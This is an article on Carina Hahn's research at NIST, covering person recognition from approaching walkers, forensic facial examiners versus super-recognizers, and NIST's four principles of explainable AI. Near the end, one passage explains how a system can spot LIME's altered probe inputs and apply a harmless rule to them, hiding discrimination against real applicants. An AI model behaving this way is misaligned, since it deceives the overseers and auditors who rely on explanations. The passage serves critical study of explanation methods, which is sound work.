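# Carina Hahn: from face-perception psychology to explainable AI research at NIST

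## Training and doctoral research on recognizing people

Carina A. Hahn is a social scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements, tests and standards. She trained in the psychology of face and person recognition. She is second author of NIST's 2021 report on explainable AI, meaning AI systems that give reasons for their outputs. According to her NIST staff page, *Carina Hahn (Fed)*, her research centers on facial forensic expertise, and on the explainable AI team she concentrated on the human side of human-machine collaboration.

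A specialist who compares two photographs for a court gives an answer and a degree of certainty, and may cite particular features as grounds. The court needs to know whether the answer is right and how the specialist arrived at it. Hahn and her colleagues at NIST study both questions experimentally; NIST's *Spotlight* (2023) mentions the factors behind a decision and the facial features that specialists consider most important. People who rely on software have similar questions about its output, which connects Hahn's work on faces to explainable AI. Her doctoral experiments did not deal with AI, but they gave her practice in the useful method of controlling what a viewer can see and when, then working out from accuracy and timing which information the viewer used.

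### Face matching and its measurement

Most people easily recognize those they know, even in very poor images, but do much worse with strangers, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on face perception. Face matching is the task of deciding whether two face images show the same person. It doesn't require memory, since both images are in view, but the people shown are usually strangers.

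Forensic facial examiners have training in detailed face comparison and work on investigations, court cases and identity checks. They typically compare a suspect with security camera footage, or check a visa applicant whom a computer system has flagged. Facial reviewers also compare faces at work, usually faster and with less training. Super-recognizers have unusually high natural ability with faces, whether or not they have training.

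Researchers often score all these groups by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots correct "same person" answers against false ones as the threshold for saying "same" moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Suppose someone rates two same-person pairs 3 and 1, and two different-person pairs 2 and −2. The same-person pair has the higher rating in three of the four possible comparisons (all except 1 against 2), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A person who is generally quick to see matches and adds a point to every rating gets the same AUC, because the order of the pairs does not change.

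### Education

Hahn earned her doctorate at the University of Texas at Dallas, where her field was cognition and neuroscience, according to NIST's staff page. The only record of the years before she earned it is her entry on Neurotree, a user-edited site about academic lineages. The entry lists her as a research assistant with Takashi Yamauchi at Texas A&M University from 2009 to 2011 and with James Pomerantz at Rice University from 2011 to 2012, then as a graduate student of Alice O'Toole at Dallas from 2012 to 2018.

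O'Toole's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists "Amanda Carina Hahn (Ph.D., 2018)" among the students she supervised, with NIST as the next employer. None of these sources includes the title of Hahn's dissertation, and a search elsewhere did not find it. O'Toole works across psychology, neuroscience and computational vision and leads the Face Perception Research Lab, according to *O'Toole, Alice J*, UT Dallas' repository page for her papers. While in that lab, Hahn also worked on the test of forensic examiners that White, Phillips and colleagues reported in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (2015).

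### Recognizing a person who walks closer

Until then, psychologists had studied person recognition mainly with still images of faces, as Yovel and O'Toole noted in *Recognizing People in Motion* (2016). But in a street or corridor, the other person is usually moving, the body is visible before the face is clear, and the view improves quickly. In *Dissecting the time course of person recognition in natural viewing environments* (2016), Hahn, O'Toole and P. Jonathon Phillips tested how viewers use this changing information. Phillips works at NIST.

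Participants first became familiar with 30 people by watching 120 videos, four of each person: walking, talking, smiling, and turning the head through 180 degrees. The test used eight-second videos of 60 people, half of them new, each walking toward the camera. The test videos of the learned people were filmed on a different day, so participants could not use hair or clothes to recognize them.

Hahn's conference poster *Contributing Factors to Human Performance on Person Recognition from Videos* (2020), which the laboratory put online after the paper came out, gives the design and statistics. In the first experiment, the video paused after about 2.7, 5.3 and 8 seconds, and at each pause viewers rated the walker from 1 (sure unfamiliar) to 5 (sure familiar). Sixteen participants saw the whole video of each walker, 18 saw two of its three segments, and 16 saw only one. A viewer in the last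 group might therefore judge a nearby walker without having seen the walker approach.

Accuracy rose steeply as the person came closer, but viewers did not seem to add up evidence along the way. At the final pause, those who had watched for the full eight seconds had no detectable advantage. The three groups differed no more than chance variation among individuals would produce (F < 1), and the middle pause gave the same result. Hahn and colleagues concluded that viewers rely on the most recent information and get nothing from the earlier footage, even though it contained cues that could have helped. With only 16 to 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, though a large one looks unlikely.

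A closer view may help simply because the face becomes sharper, or because viewers switch from one source of information to another. In the second experiment, 33 participants saw the whole person, 18 saw only the face, with the body blurred, and 15 saw only the body, with the face blurred.

- With the face visible, alone or as part of the whole person, accuracy improved as the walker approached.
- With only the body visible, accuracy stayed about level from the first pause to the last.
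- At the first pause, when the walker was farthest away, viewers of the whole person did better than viewers of the face alone. At the two later pauses the body added nothing measurable to the face.

There is good evidence that recognition from the face improved while recognition from the body stayed steady (p < .001 for the interaction). The evidence that the body contributes something of its own is weaker, because it depends on the comparison at the first pause, where the p-value was .044 and the effect size, partial eta squared, was .06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The walkers in the body-only videos were also moving, so viewers could have used shape, gait or both, and the experiment did not separate them.

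In a second test, the same participants watched the video without pauses and answered "familiar" or "unfamiliar" as soon as they felt confident. Those who could see only the body answered fastest. Hahn and colleagues took this as a sign that people know, at some level, when each kind of information is most useful, since a face becomes clearer as the person approaches, while a body is about as informative at a distance as it is close up. Impatience with a hard task could produce the same pattern. The timing figures include only correct answers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

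In *Recognizing Whole People in Natural Environments*, another poster from the project, Hahn, O'Toole and Phillips (2020) reported that viewers in all three groups became more confident as the walker came closer. Those who saw only bodies gained less confidence than those who could see a face, and their accuracy did not improve. Viewers were also more confident when they did not expect to see more video. Their response bias, the general readiness to answer one way rather than the other, shifted strongly depending on whether they expected a closer view. The same few seconds of film could therefore lead to a different answer depending on what the viewer expected next, an effect that a test built on single photographs cannot detect.

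Other researchers have since drawn on the finding about distance. In *The relative contribution of face and body for person recognition in infancy*, which O'Toole co-authored, infants aged five to seven months watched videos of people approaching. Veranic (2025) cited the finding in *Close encounters*, which examines how physical closeness affects the way people judge one another.

### Brain activity during the approach

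Hahn and O'Toole (2017), in *Recognizing approaching walkers*, ran the task in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Participants again learned to recognize 30 people from videos, then watched videos of 60 people, half of them new, approaching from about 13 meters away. The scanner imaged the whole brain every two seconds, or four times per video, as the walker came closer.

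The analysis relied on decoding. A researcher trains a statistical classifier on patterns of activity from one brain region, then tests it on scans that the training left out. If the classifier can tell scans of learned people from scans of strangers better than chance, the activity in that region carries information about familiarity. Hahn and O'Toole looked at regions that respond to faces (the occipital face area, for example), to bodies (the extrastriate and fusiform body areas) and to the way living things move (the posterior superior temporal sulcus). Decoding succeeded in different places as the walker approached:

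| Part of the video | Where the classifier detected familiarity |
|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds, farthest | Posterior superior temporal sulcus (both hemispheres combined) |
| 2–4 seconds | Extrastriate body area (both hemispheres); left fusiform body area |
| 4–6 seconds | Occipital face area (right, and both hemispheres); fusiform body area and posterior superior temporal sulcus (both hemispheres); face- and body-selective tissue spread across the ventral temporal cortex |
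| 6–8 seconds, closest | Left fusiform body area |

Decoding was most robust in the third window, when the face came into clearer view and participants, on average, made their decisions. *Classifying neural responses to familiar and unfamiliar people over viewing distances*, a preliminary conference poster by Hahn, O'Toole and Phillips with data from 12 participants, puts the average response at 4.86 seconds. Participants were good at telling learned people from strangers, with a d′ of 1.97. A viewer who could not tell them apart would score zero, while one who called about 84% of the learned people and about 16% of the strangers familiar would score 1.97.

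The poster's significant results have p-values from .011 to below .0001, so the decoding was unlikely to be luck, but p-values don't measure how often the classifier was right. Some of the regions were very small. The occipital face area averaged 23 voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain) with both hemispheres combined, and the researchers could locate it on both sides in only eight of the 12 people, so a failure to decode from it at a given distance means little. The analysis also changed between the poster and the published paper. In the poster, body-selective tissue spread across the ventral temporal cortex allowed decoding but face-selective tissue did not, while the paper reported success with both.

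Even so, the order of events fits the behavioral experiments. While the walker was far away and the face was hard to see, information about familiarity appeared in brain regions that respond to movement and bodies. Face regions joined in as the face became clear. This is a correlation, since a region can carry information that the brain does not use for the decision. Together, the two studies give good reason to think that people use more than the face to recognize others in everyday settings, and that what they rely on changes with distance. But both studies tested only mild familiarity, gained in a laboratory from four short clips of each person, so the findings may not apply to recognizing a spouse or an old friend.

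### From words to body shapes

Hahn also studied how people describe bodies. In an early study, *A Perceptual Space for Describing Human Bodies*, Hill, Hahn and O'Toole (2014) had each participant judge how well 27 descriptive terms applied to 75 bodies, or 2,025 judgments per person. They then used a statistical method called correspondence analysis to place the terms and bodies on a common map, with separate analyses for men and women.

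Hill, Streuber and colleagues (2016) connected such a language-based map to physical measurements in *Creating Body Shapes From Verbal Descriptions by Linking Similarity Spaces*. They used three-dimensional laser scans of 2,094 people to compute the main ways in which bodies vary, and found that these were related to the dimensions derived from the words. Using this link, they could build a three-dimensional body of the right general type from a handful of terms such as "curvy" or "long-legged."

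In *Body Talk* (2016), Streuber, Quiros-Ramirez and colleagues, again including Hahn, turned the idea into a tool for making avatars. In one demonstration, 15 people rated a single photograph of a celebrity, and the system produced a three-dimensional figure that could move. According to a news item, also titled *Body Talk*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where part of the team worked, measurements taken from such figures were accurate enough for many clothing sizes. Hahn was also among the inventors on the patent application that followed, *Crowdshaping Realistic 3D Avatars with Words* (Streuber, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017).

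These papers are about describing bodies rather than recognizing people. They show that people share an understanding of body shape that corresponds to real physical differences, which is useful for identifying people at a distance. A keynote speaker at ICPRAM (2024), a conference on pattern recognition, cited both 2016 papers while discussing the body as a means of identification. The speaker acknowledged the main drawback, which is that body shape is not unique to one person.

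### Early ties to NIST

Hahn's connection with NIST, her later employer, goes back almost to the start of her doctorate. O'Toole's list of conference presentations includes a 2013 abstract that Hahn and Phillips coauthored on the time course of person recognition, and NIST's publication database credits the approaching-walker paper to Phillips, Hahn and O'Toole (2015). NIST also funded O'Toole's laboratory, supporting her work on face recognition algorithms as early as 1998 and giving her $85,000 from 2014 to 2018 to design a test for forensic face identification experts.

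## Measuring how experts identify faces

Courts and police forces relied on facial examiners before researchers had much evidence that examiners were better than anyone else at identifying faces. Nearly all the research had tested untrained people, who get 20 to 30% of answers wrong when they match photographs of strangers, even photographs taken on the same day. Police and passport officers did no better than students. White and colleagues tested whether examiners did better. Hahn helped design the study and collect and analyze the data.

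### Examiners, students and software in 2015

In May 2014, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body that writes guidance on comparing faces, met at the FBI Academy in Virginia. The researchers tested 27 attendees who regularly compared faces at work and, as controls, 14 who did not, such as managers and technical staff. The controls knew the field and had some stake in doing well, so comparing the two groups helped to show whether examiners succeed merely by trying harder. The researchers also tested 32 students in Sydney.

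Everyone took three tests:

- The Glasgow Face Matching Test has 40 pairs of good photographs, and its makers had published typical scores for the public.
- The Person Identification Challenge Test has 40 pairs that defeated leading algorithms completely, with part of the body in view.
- The Expertise in Facial Comparison Test has 168 difficult pairs, half of them upside down. Participants saw each pair for two seconds and, about an hour later, for 30 seconds.

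*Accuracy of Facial Forensic Examiners and Super-Recognizers*, a set of slides by Phillips, gives average scores on the Glasgow test of 93.1% for examiners, 88.4% for controls, 83.4% for students and 81.3% for the public. The order was the same in all six conditions across the three tests, but the examiners' lead over the controls was sometimes small. Examiners clearly outperformed both controls and students when given 30 seconds per pair, but only the students when given two seconds.

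Turning the faces upside down reduced students' accuracy more than examiners'. White and colleagues had expected examiners to lose the most, because inversion disrupts the quick impression of a whole face that people normally rely on, and earlier studies had found that people with exceptional face skills lose more accuracy from it than others do. The examiners' smaller loss and the benefit of extra time both fit their training, which teaches them to compare faces slowly, feature by feature. Participants had already seen the same pairs, so practice may explain part of the improvement at 30 seconds, but examiners would have had to gain more from practice than everyone else.

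With 30 seconds per upright pair, a single examiner had an average AUC of 0.936, while the algorithm scored 0.687. The test put the algorithm at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked pairs that were difficult for earlier algorithms, though they also picked pairs that people often got wrong. Averaging several people's ratings greatly improved accuracy. The combined ratings of eight students reached an AUC of 0.973, higher than the average for one examiner.

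David White, the lead author, called the results good news in a release from his university, UNSW (2015). He added that the photographs were of fairly good quality, taken in favorable light with the subjects looking straight at the camera, conditions that surveillance footage often lacks.

### Examiners with their own tools

Examiners also spend far more than thirty seconds on a real case, which can take days or weeks. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave participants three months to compare 20 pairs of faces, except for students, who took the test in one sitting. Examiners worked in their own laboratories with their usual software and methods. Hahn helped analyze the data.

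The test had only 20 pairs because examiners had said in advance that they would do no more. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, an uneven split that stopped participants from working out the last answers by elimination. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share scoring above the 95th percentile of students |
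|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – |

All three groups of face specialists did better than the fingerprint examiners and the students. The differences among the three were not statistically significant. The test had 12 matching and eight non-matching pairs, so the AUC is based on 96 comparisons between a matching pair and a non-matching one. The typical examiner put about seven of these in the wrong order.

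Individuals varied so much that job title was a poor guide to a person's skill. Each specialist group included at least one person who scored below the typical student, and every group except the students had someone who made no errors. A court that hears from an examiner would benefit from seeing that examiner's own test results.

Phillips and colleagues also ran four deep neural networks on the same pairs. One from 2015 scored 0.68, level with the students, and one from 2016 scored 0.76. Two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96, and the better one beat 73% of the face specialists. Within a few years, the examiners' large lead over software had disappeared. These scores are too old to indicate how well the face recognition systems of 2026 perform.

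Averaging each examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave the best results, with a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than averaging two examiners' ratings. The statistical test treated all 1,596 pairs of examiners as separate observations, although they came from only 57 people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A perfect score on 20 pairs of faces also doesn't show that errors would be rare in casework. Still, the finding raises the question of whether laboratories that have a second examiner check the first one's work would get better results by using good software instead.

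In 2020 Hahn shared in a team Gold Medal from the US Department of Commerce.

### What accuracy scores leave out

Because AUC reflects only the order of the ratings, someone who rates every matching pair +1 and every non-matching pair −1 gets the same perfect score as someone who rates them +3 and −3, even though a jury would hear two very different opinions. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied such differences in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, using the 2018 data to compare the 57 examiners with the 13 super-recognizers, none of whom had forensic training.

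They began from the finding that the two groups were equally accurate (p = .56 for the difference). The medians were 0.93 and 0.83, but the scores overlapped heavily. If you picked one examiner and one super-recognizer at random, the odds on which had scored higher would be about 55 to 45. Thirteen people are still too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy, which could partly explain some of the contrasts below.

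Examiners used all seven points of the scale, and their most common answers were +2 for matching pairs and −2 for non-matching ones. Super-recognizers most often chose +3 and −3 and avoided zero, which meant that the evidence favored neither answer. Examiners were as confident about non-matches as about matches, while super-recognizers were more cautious about non-matches. The statistical tests pooled all the judgments in each group, so a few super-recognizers who often gave extreme answers could have had a large influence on the results.

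If an identification depends on the evidence, two people who look at the same pair of faces should reach the same conclusion. Hahn and colleagues measured this agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.48 between pairs of examiners, which is fair by a common rule of thumb, and 0.26 between pairs of super-recognizers, which is poor.

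To check the difference, the researchers redrew the 20 face pairs at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated agreement each time. The gap between the groups had a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.35. This method accounts for comparing each participant with many others, and it shows that the gap does not depend on one or two photographs. It does not show whether another 13 super-recognizers would produce a similar gap. The wording of the scale may also have helped the examiners, because the researchers had developed it with forensic practitioners. Hahn and colleagues suggested that super-recognizers might agree more often on a scale they had helped develop.

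**Confidence.** The researchers measured confidence as the distance from zero, so −3 and +3 both counted as 3. Both groups had some insight into their own ability. People who were more confident on average tended to be more accurate, and people who found the test harder tended to do worse. The correlation between confidence and accuracy (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 for examiners and 0.54 for super-recognizers. This means the more confident of two examiners would also be the more accurate about 65% of the time, compared with about 77% for two super-recognizers.

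That result concerns people, but a court has to weigh a particular judgment, so the error rates that Phillips and colleagues reported are closer to what it needs. Examiners gave +3 to two different people in 0.9% of cases, about four judgments out of 456, and −3 to two images of the same person in 1.8% of cases. Super-recognizers made the first mistake about as rarely as examiners but made the second more often.

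Hahn and colleagues warned that treating a super-recognizer's "+3" like an examiner's could lead to miscarriages of justice. This seems right, because super-recognizers usually give a match the top rating, while examiners more often hold back. The same rating therefore reflects different degrees of certainty. The agreement of 0.48 among examiners is not entirely reassuring, since the strength of the evidence a court hears still depends noticeably on which examiner did the work.

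The cause of these habits is unclear. Training may teach examiners to avoid extreme answers, or the profession may attract and keep people who are already cautious. Hahn and colleagues proposed following super-recognizers through forensic training to see whether their use of the scale changes.

### A second comparison with super-recognizers

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found a similar contrast with a larger sample of super-recognizers. They used the 2018 proficiency test of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which also has 20 pairs but uses an 11-point scale. Sixteen examiners averaged 91.0%, 37 super-recognizers 88.0% and ten open-source neural networks 87.6%, with no significant differences among them. Novices averaged 76.2%. Nineteen forensic laboratories that submitted group answers scored highest, at 97.4%.

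On average, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the test, and super-recognizers reported spending 1.1 hours. Nearly 10% of the examiners' answers were "inconclusive," compared with 0.27% of the super-recognizers'. Towler and colleagues also gave seven super-recognizers the upright faces from the 2015 test, and they did especially well with only two seconds per pair. There is now good evidence that super-recognizers work quickly and with great confidence, while examiners work slowly and with more reserve.

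The evidence on super-recognizers' mistakes is less consistent. In the European test, many of their errors were confident judgments that two different people were the same person, which can put an innocent person in prison. Examiners never made this error. In the 2018 data, most of the super-recognizers' confident errors were missed matches. The studies used different images, scales and people, so it is too early to tell a police force which kind of error to expect from its super-recognizers.

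### Doubts about examiners' expertise

Claydon, Fysh and colleagues (2022) at the University of Kent got a less favourable result for examiners. In *Facial comparison behaviour of forensic facial examiners*, they tracked the eye movements of five examiners, eight fingerprint analysts and 30 students while they matched faces. The examiners did not consistently beat either of the other groups, and all three groups looked at the faces in similar ways.

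All five examiners worked for one British organization. Their experience ranged from six months to seven years, and some were still being mentored at work. They made their decisions at a screen, with their heads on a chin rest, and without casework tools. Examiners varied so widely in the 2018 study that five from a single office could easily be ordinary. The Kent result is therefore weak evidence against examiners as a profession, though it is a reason not to assume that every examiner is an expert.

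Part of the examiners' skill may not be specific to faces. In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) gave face, fingerprint and firearms examiners tests in all three fields. Examiners did best in their own field, but they also beat novices in the others. The study included only 13 face examiners, although the researchers had planned for 50 in each group. The results fit the 2018 finding that fingerprint examiners did better with faces than students did. Practice at close visual comparison could explain this, but so could natural talent or professionals' willingness to work carefully on a test.

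The way researchers recruited examiners is another reason for caution. The 2015 participants were attending a meeting of the body that sets guidance for their field. For the 2018 study, NIST emailed that group and a similar committee, and Phillips used his slides to invite interested people to write to him, offering them their results. Examiners who doubt their own ability have little reason to volunteer. The studies therefore give a good idea of what capable, engaged examiners can do, but probably overstate the performance of the profession as a whole. The super-recognizers were not an ordinary sample either, since most had qualified through high scores on earlier face tests.

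### Harder faces and better tests

The photographs in the main studies showed faces from the front and without disguise. In the preprint *Who Is That?*, which Hahn coauthored, Yates, Cavazos and colleagues (2023) tested examiners, reviewers and students on faces of another race, disguised faces and memory for faces. The published version, *Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers* (Yates, Cavazos and Jeckeln, 2024), describes the test with faces of another race more clearly. Examiners beat the untrained participants on faces of their own race but had no advantage on faces of another race.

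They were also better at seeing through impersonation, when someone tries to look like another person, but not consistently better at seeing through evasion, when someone tries not to look like themselves. Their memory for faces was only marginally better than the other groups'. The result for faces of other races is the most worrying, since examiners cannot choose whose face appears in a case. But examiners may do better at work, because these laboratory tests did not give them their usual time and tools. *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification* (Noyes, Moreton and colleagues, 2025) did find that examiners and professional teams had an advantage when masks covered part of the face.

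If individuals vary this much, laboratories need to test their staff regularly, and a fixed set of images is no use once an examiner has seen it. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (Jeckeln and O'Toole, 2021) describes an alternative that Hahn helped develop. Each of the test's 225 questions shows three images, two of one person and one of somebody else, and the participant picks the odd one out. Exactly one choice is always right, so a general tendency to answer "same" or "different" cannot affect the score.

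Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each person is and how hard each question is, on a single scale. Once testers know the difficulty of every question, they can build new tests that are as hard as the old ones, so an examiner could take a fresh test each year and compare the scores. Jeckeln and O'Toole have since worked on a version with African American and Caucasian faces, which would help measure the weakness that Yates and colleagues found (*Constructing the Cross-race Triad Identity Matching (CRTIM) test*, 2025).

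### Which features specialists choose

Hahn's latest study, *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), uses images from the three-image test to examine how specialists reach a decision. Twenty-seven examiners and reviewers saw images of two similar-looking people and a third image, completely covered, of one of the two. They uncovered the hidden face one feature at a time until they were ready to say whose it was. Participants earned 100 points for a correct answer and lost 200 for a wrong one. They could uncover the first feature without losing points, but lost 30 points for each further one.

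Some participants chose the features themselves, and they decided after a single feature, usually the ears, 76% of the time. For others, the researchers fixed the order. These participants decided after the first feature 55% of the time when the two people looked very different on that feature, and 35% of the time when they looked alike. Accuracy was generally above 90% throughout, compared with 50% for guessing, so specialists seem to have a good sense of when they have seen enough.

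Specialists were less good at choosing which features to examine. Their preference for ears was useful, since participants who saw only the ears were right 93% of the time. Participants were about as accurate when they saw only the forehead (94%), but specialists rarely chose it. Across all nine features, there was no reliable link between how often specialists picked a feature and how accurate it made them (r = 0.24, p = .53). The forehead figure comes from so few trials that the true rate could be as low as 71%, and the images came from a small, deliberately difficult set of mainly Caucasian and East Asian faces.

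Uncovering more features did not make people more accurate. Hahn and colleagues suggested that specialists may rely mainly on the last feature they uncovered, which would match her doctoral finding that viewers judge an approaching walker from the most recent view. A simpler explanation is that participants, who chose when to stop, probably uncovered more of the face when the decision was hard, so the extra information may only have made up for the extra difficulty. An experiment that sets the number of features in advance could distinguish between these explanations, and Hahn and colleagues propose a similar design for future work.

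## Explainable AI at NIST, 2020 to 2022

By 2020, software was helping decide who got a loan and recommending jail sentences. Laws such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act required reasons for some of these decisions, but researchers had no settled way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Phillips led a NIST project to define what makes an explanation good, as a first step toward measuring it. Hahn was second author of the resulting report, which also covers how well people explain their own decisions.

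### From draft to final report

On August 18, 2020, Phillips, Hahn and three colleagues invited criticism of the principles they proposed in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*. The other authors were Peter Fontana, a computer scientist; David Broniatowski, who also wrote a companion report on the psychology of explanation; and Mark Przybocki, who had worked on NIST's evaluations of software that recognizes people by their voices. In a NIST news release, Phillips said he didn't think anyone knew yet "what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

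NIST lists 54 submissions from companies, trade groups, researchers and members of the public. In one of the shortest, an email titled *NIST Draft on Explainability*, Robert Hoffman (2020) of the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition called each of the four principles "a myth" but did not say why. In *ICO/Turing Institute national UK guidance on AI explainability*, Leslie (2020) pointed out that the draft left out British guidance he had helped to write. The final version discusses that guidance and cites a 2021 paper on principles of explanation that Hoffman coauthored.

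NIST then held an online workshop from January 26 to 28, 2021, which drew 563 people. Hahn moderated the panel on how explainable AI fits into trustworthy AI and gave the first day's closing remarks, according to the agenda for NIST's *Explainable AI Workshop*. Her panelists came from Google, Microsoft and Bank of America, all of which had commented on the draft. They suggested that explanations can help developers find faults and help an organization decide when a person should have the final say. Amy Yates, a NIST mathematician, moderated a panel on explanations over the life of an AI system, and Fontana moderated one on risk. People in the smaller discussion groups warned that explanations also carry risks, including to privacy and security. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2022) recorded these views in *NIST Explainable AI Workshop Summary* without endorsing them.

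The final report came out in September 2021, with Yates and Kristen Greene as additional authors and a new section on managing risk. Hahn focused on the human side of the project, but the report does not credit sections to individual authors.

### The four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The output is what the system decides or does, such as refusing a loan or steering a car. The process is the design, data and workflow behind it. Not every AI system needs to be explainable, but one that does should follow four principles:

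- Explanation: the system supplies or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both. A false or baffling reason still satisfies this principle.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced its output, or how the system works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

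Phillips and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with a system that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, which is outside the system's domain, the system should answer that it could not find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is so blurry that the system's confidence falls below a set threshold, the system should report that it found a bird but cannot identify the species.

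These cases need different safeguards. Suppose a simple classifier has to divide 100% among three species and answers only if one species gets at least 80%. A blurry photo of a bird might get 40%, 35% and 25%, so the classifier would give no answer. But a photo of a red apple might get 90% for "cardinal," because the classifier has no category for things that aren't birds. Hadjimichael (2020) made this objection on behalf of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, writing that a system trained only to tell birds apart "cannot help but find a bird." Its designers would have to add a separate check for whether the picture contains a bird.

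ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020) reprints the draft's wording, which required a system to be operating as designed *or* to be sufficiently confident. The final version changed "or" to "and," so the classifier that was 90% sure about the apple would fail, though it would have passed under the draft.

Boggs (2020), of the technology contractor Leidos, argued that the blurry picture of a bird shows a limit of information rather than of knowledge. He suggested that a clear photograph of a species missing from the training data would be a better example. Phillips and colleagues kept the blurry bird, but Boggs's example is probably harder in practice, since nothing about the picture looks wrong.

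### Accurate explanations and correct decisions

Decision accuracy is whether the system's answer is right, and explanation accuracy is whether the explanation reflects how the system reached that answer. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a bird classifier correctly identifies a cardinal, and the explanation highlights the bird's crest. The explanation is inaccurate if the classifier actually relied on the garden feeder in the background. If the classifier mistakes another red bird for a cardinal because of its red feathers, an explanation that gives the feathers as the reason is still accurate.

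The second kind of case is often more useful than the first because it shows the user what went wrong. Phillips and colleagues give an example from Hahn's field, where software shows a facial examiner which parts of a face are useful for a comparison. An accurate explanation can help the examiner judge whether two faces match, but an inaccurate one could lead to a wrong identification.

False explanations can also be deliberate. LIME, a widely used method, explains one decision by making many small changes to the input, recording the system's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. The report describes work by Slack and colleagues showing how a developer can defeat it. The developer's system recognizes the altered inputs, which look different from real cases, and applies a harmless rule to them. The system could therefore discriminate against real applicants while LIME's explanation made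 it look fair.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is right. For an image classifier, they can delete the pixels that the explanation marks as most important and measure how far the classifier's score falls. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was probably wrong. But deleting pixels also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, and that may cause part of the fall in the score. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the classifier on the altered pictures before measuring its accuracy again.

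### Accuracy against understanding

A highly accurate explanation can be too detailed to be useful. In its comments on the draft, Google (2020) gave the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. No person could understand a full account of how those numbers interacted to produce one sentence. Hadjimichael asked NIST to discuss the problem, and the final report uses the analogy of a neuroscience professor describing a new finding. The professor gives a colleague the technical details, a student the main points, and the professor's parents an even simpler version. The simpler versions omit details but can still be accurate.

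More detail doesn't always improve understanding, even for the same audience. The report cites an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict a model's estimate of a house's price. People sometimes predicted better with a less transparent model, perhaps because the more transparent one overloaded them with information.

Phillips and colleagues therefore sort explanations by purpose and style. Purpose is why somebody wants the explanation: a developer may be looking for a fault, while a regulator wants to know whether the system complies with the law. Style has three parts:

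- The level of detail runs from sparse to extensive.
- The interaction may be declarative, where the system always gives the same kind of explanation; one-way, where the user can choose what to ask; or two-way, where the system can ask questions back.
- The format may be a graph, written or spoken words, or an alarm.

"Tornado Warning: Take Action!" is a sparse, declarative explanation. It leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but people can understand it at once, which matters because they need to act quickly. An engineer investigating a faulty system has time for a long report and may want to ask questions.

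The draft instead had five types of explanation, classified mainly by who benefited. IEEE (2020), a professional association for engineers, criticized them as circular and overlapping, and Boggs thought they were purposes rather than types. The new scheme is better because it separates what people need from how they get it, but it gives no rule for choosing a style once the purpose is known. The final report's abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation," although they are no longer in the text.

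### Holding people to the same principles

Courts, patients and employers expect people to explain their decisions too. Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research on whether people meet the four principles when they explain their own judgments, as opposed to events in the world, and concluded that these explanations are "largely unreliable." Much of the evidence comes from face research, including work by Hahn's colleagues.

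**Explanation.** People readily give reasons for their judgments, but doing so can make those judgments worse. Phillips and colleagues cite Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's 1990 research on "verbal overshadowing," in which people who described a face in words were later worse at recognizing it. Skilled people may be especially prone to this interference, because practice makes a skill more automatic and harder to put into words. They also cite evidence that people detect lies better through indirect tests than when asked directly whether someone is lying. Requiring experts to explain every decision could therefore make those decisions somewhat less accurate. But describing a face from memory is different from comparing two photographs, so the face research doesn't show that writing notes reduces a facial examiner's accuracy.

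Phillips and colleagues test the "Meaningful" principle by asking whether listeners reach the conclusion the speaker intended and whether they agree with one another about what it was. Forensic testimony often fails these tests. Jackson and colleagues, who studied how juries understand such evidence, found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists were misleading or easy to confuse. This matters for the seven-point scale that examiners used in the 2018 face study, because a carefully chosen "+2" is little use if jurors take it to mean certainty.

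**Explanation accuracy.** Studies of "choice blindness" show that people can explain their own choices inaccurately. In the first, by Johansson and colleagues (2005), participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. Later studies found the same effect with jam, tea and answers to moral questions.

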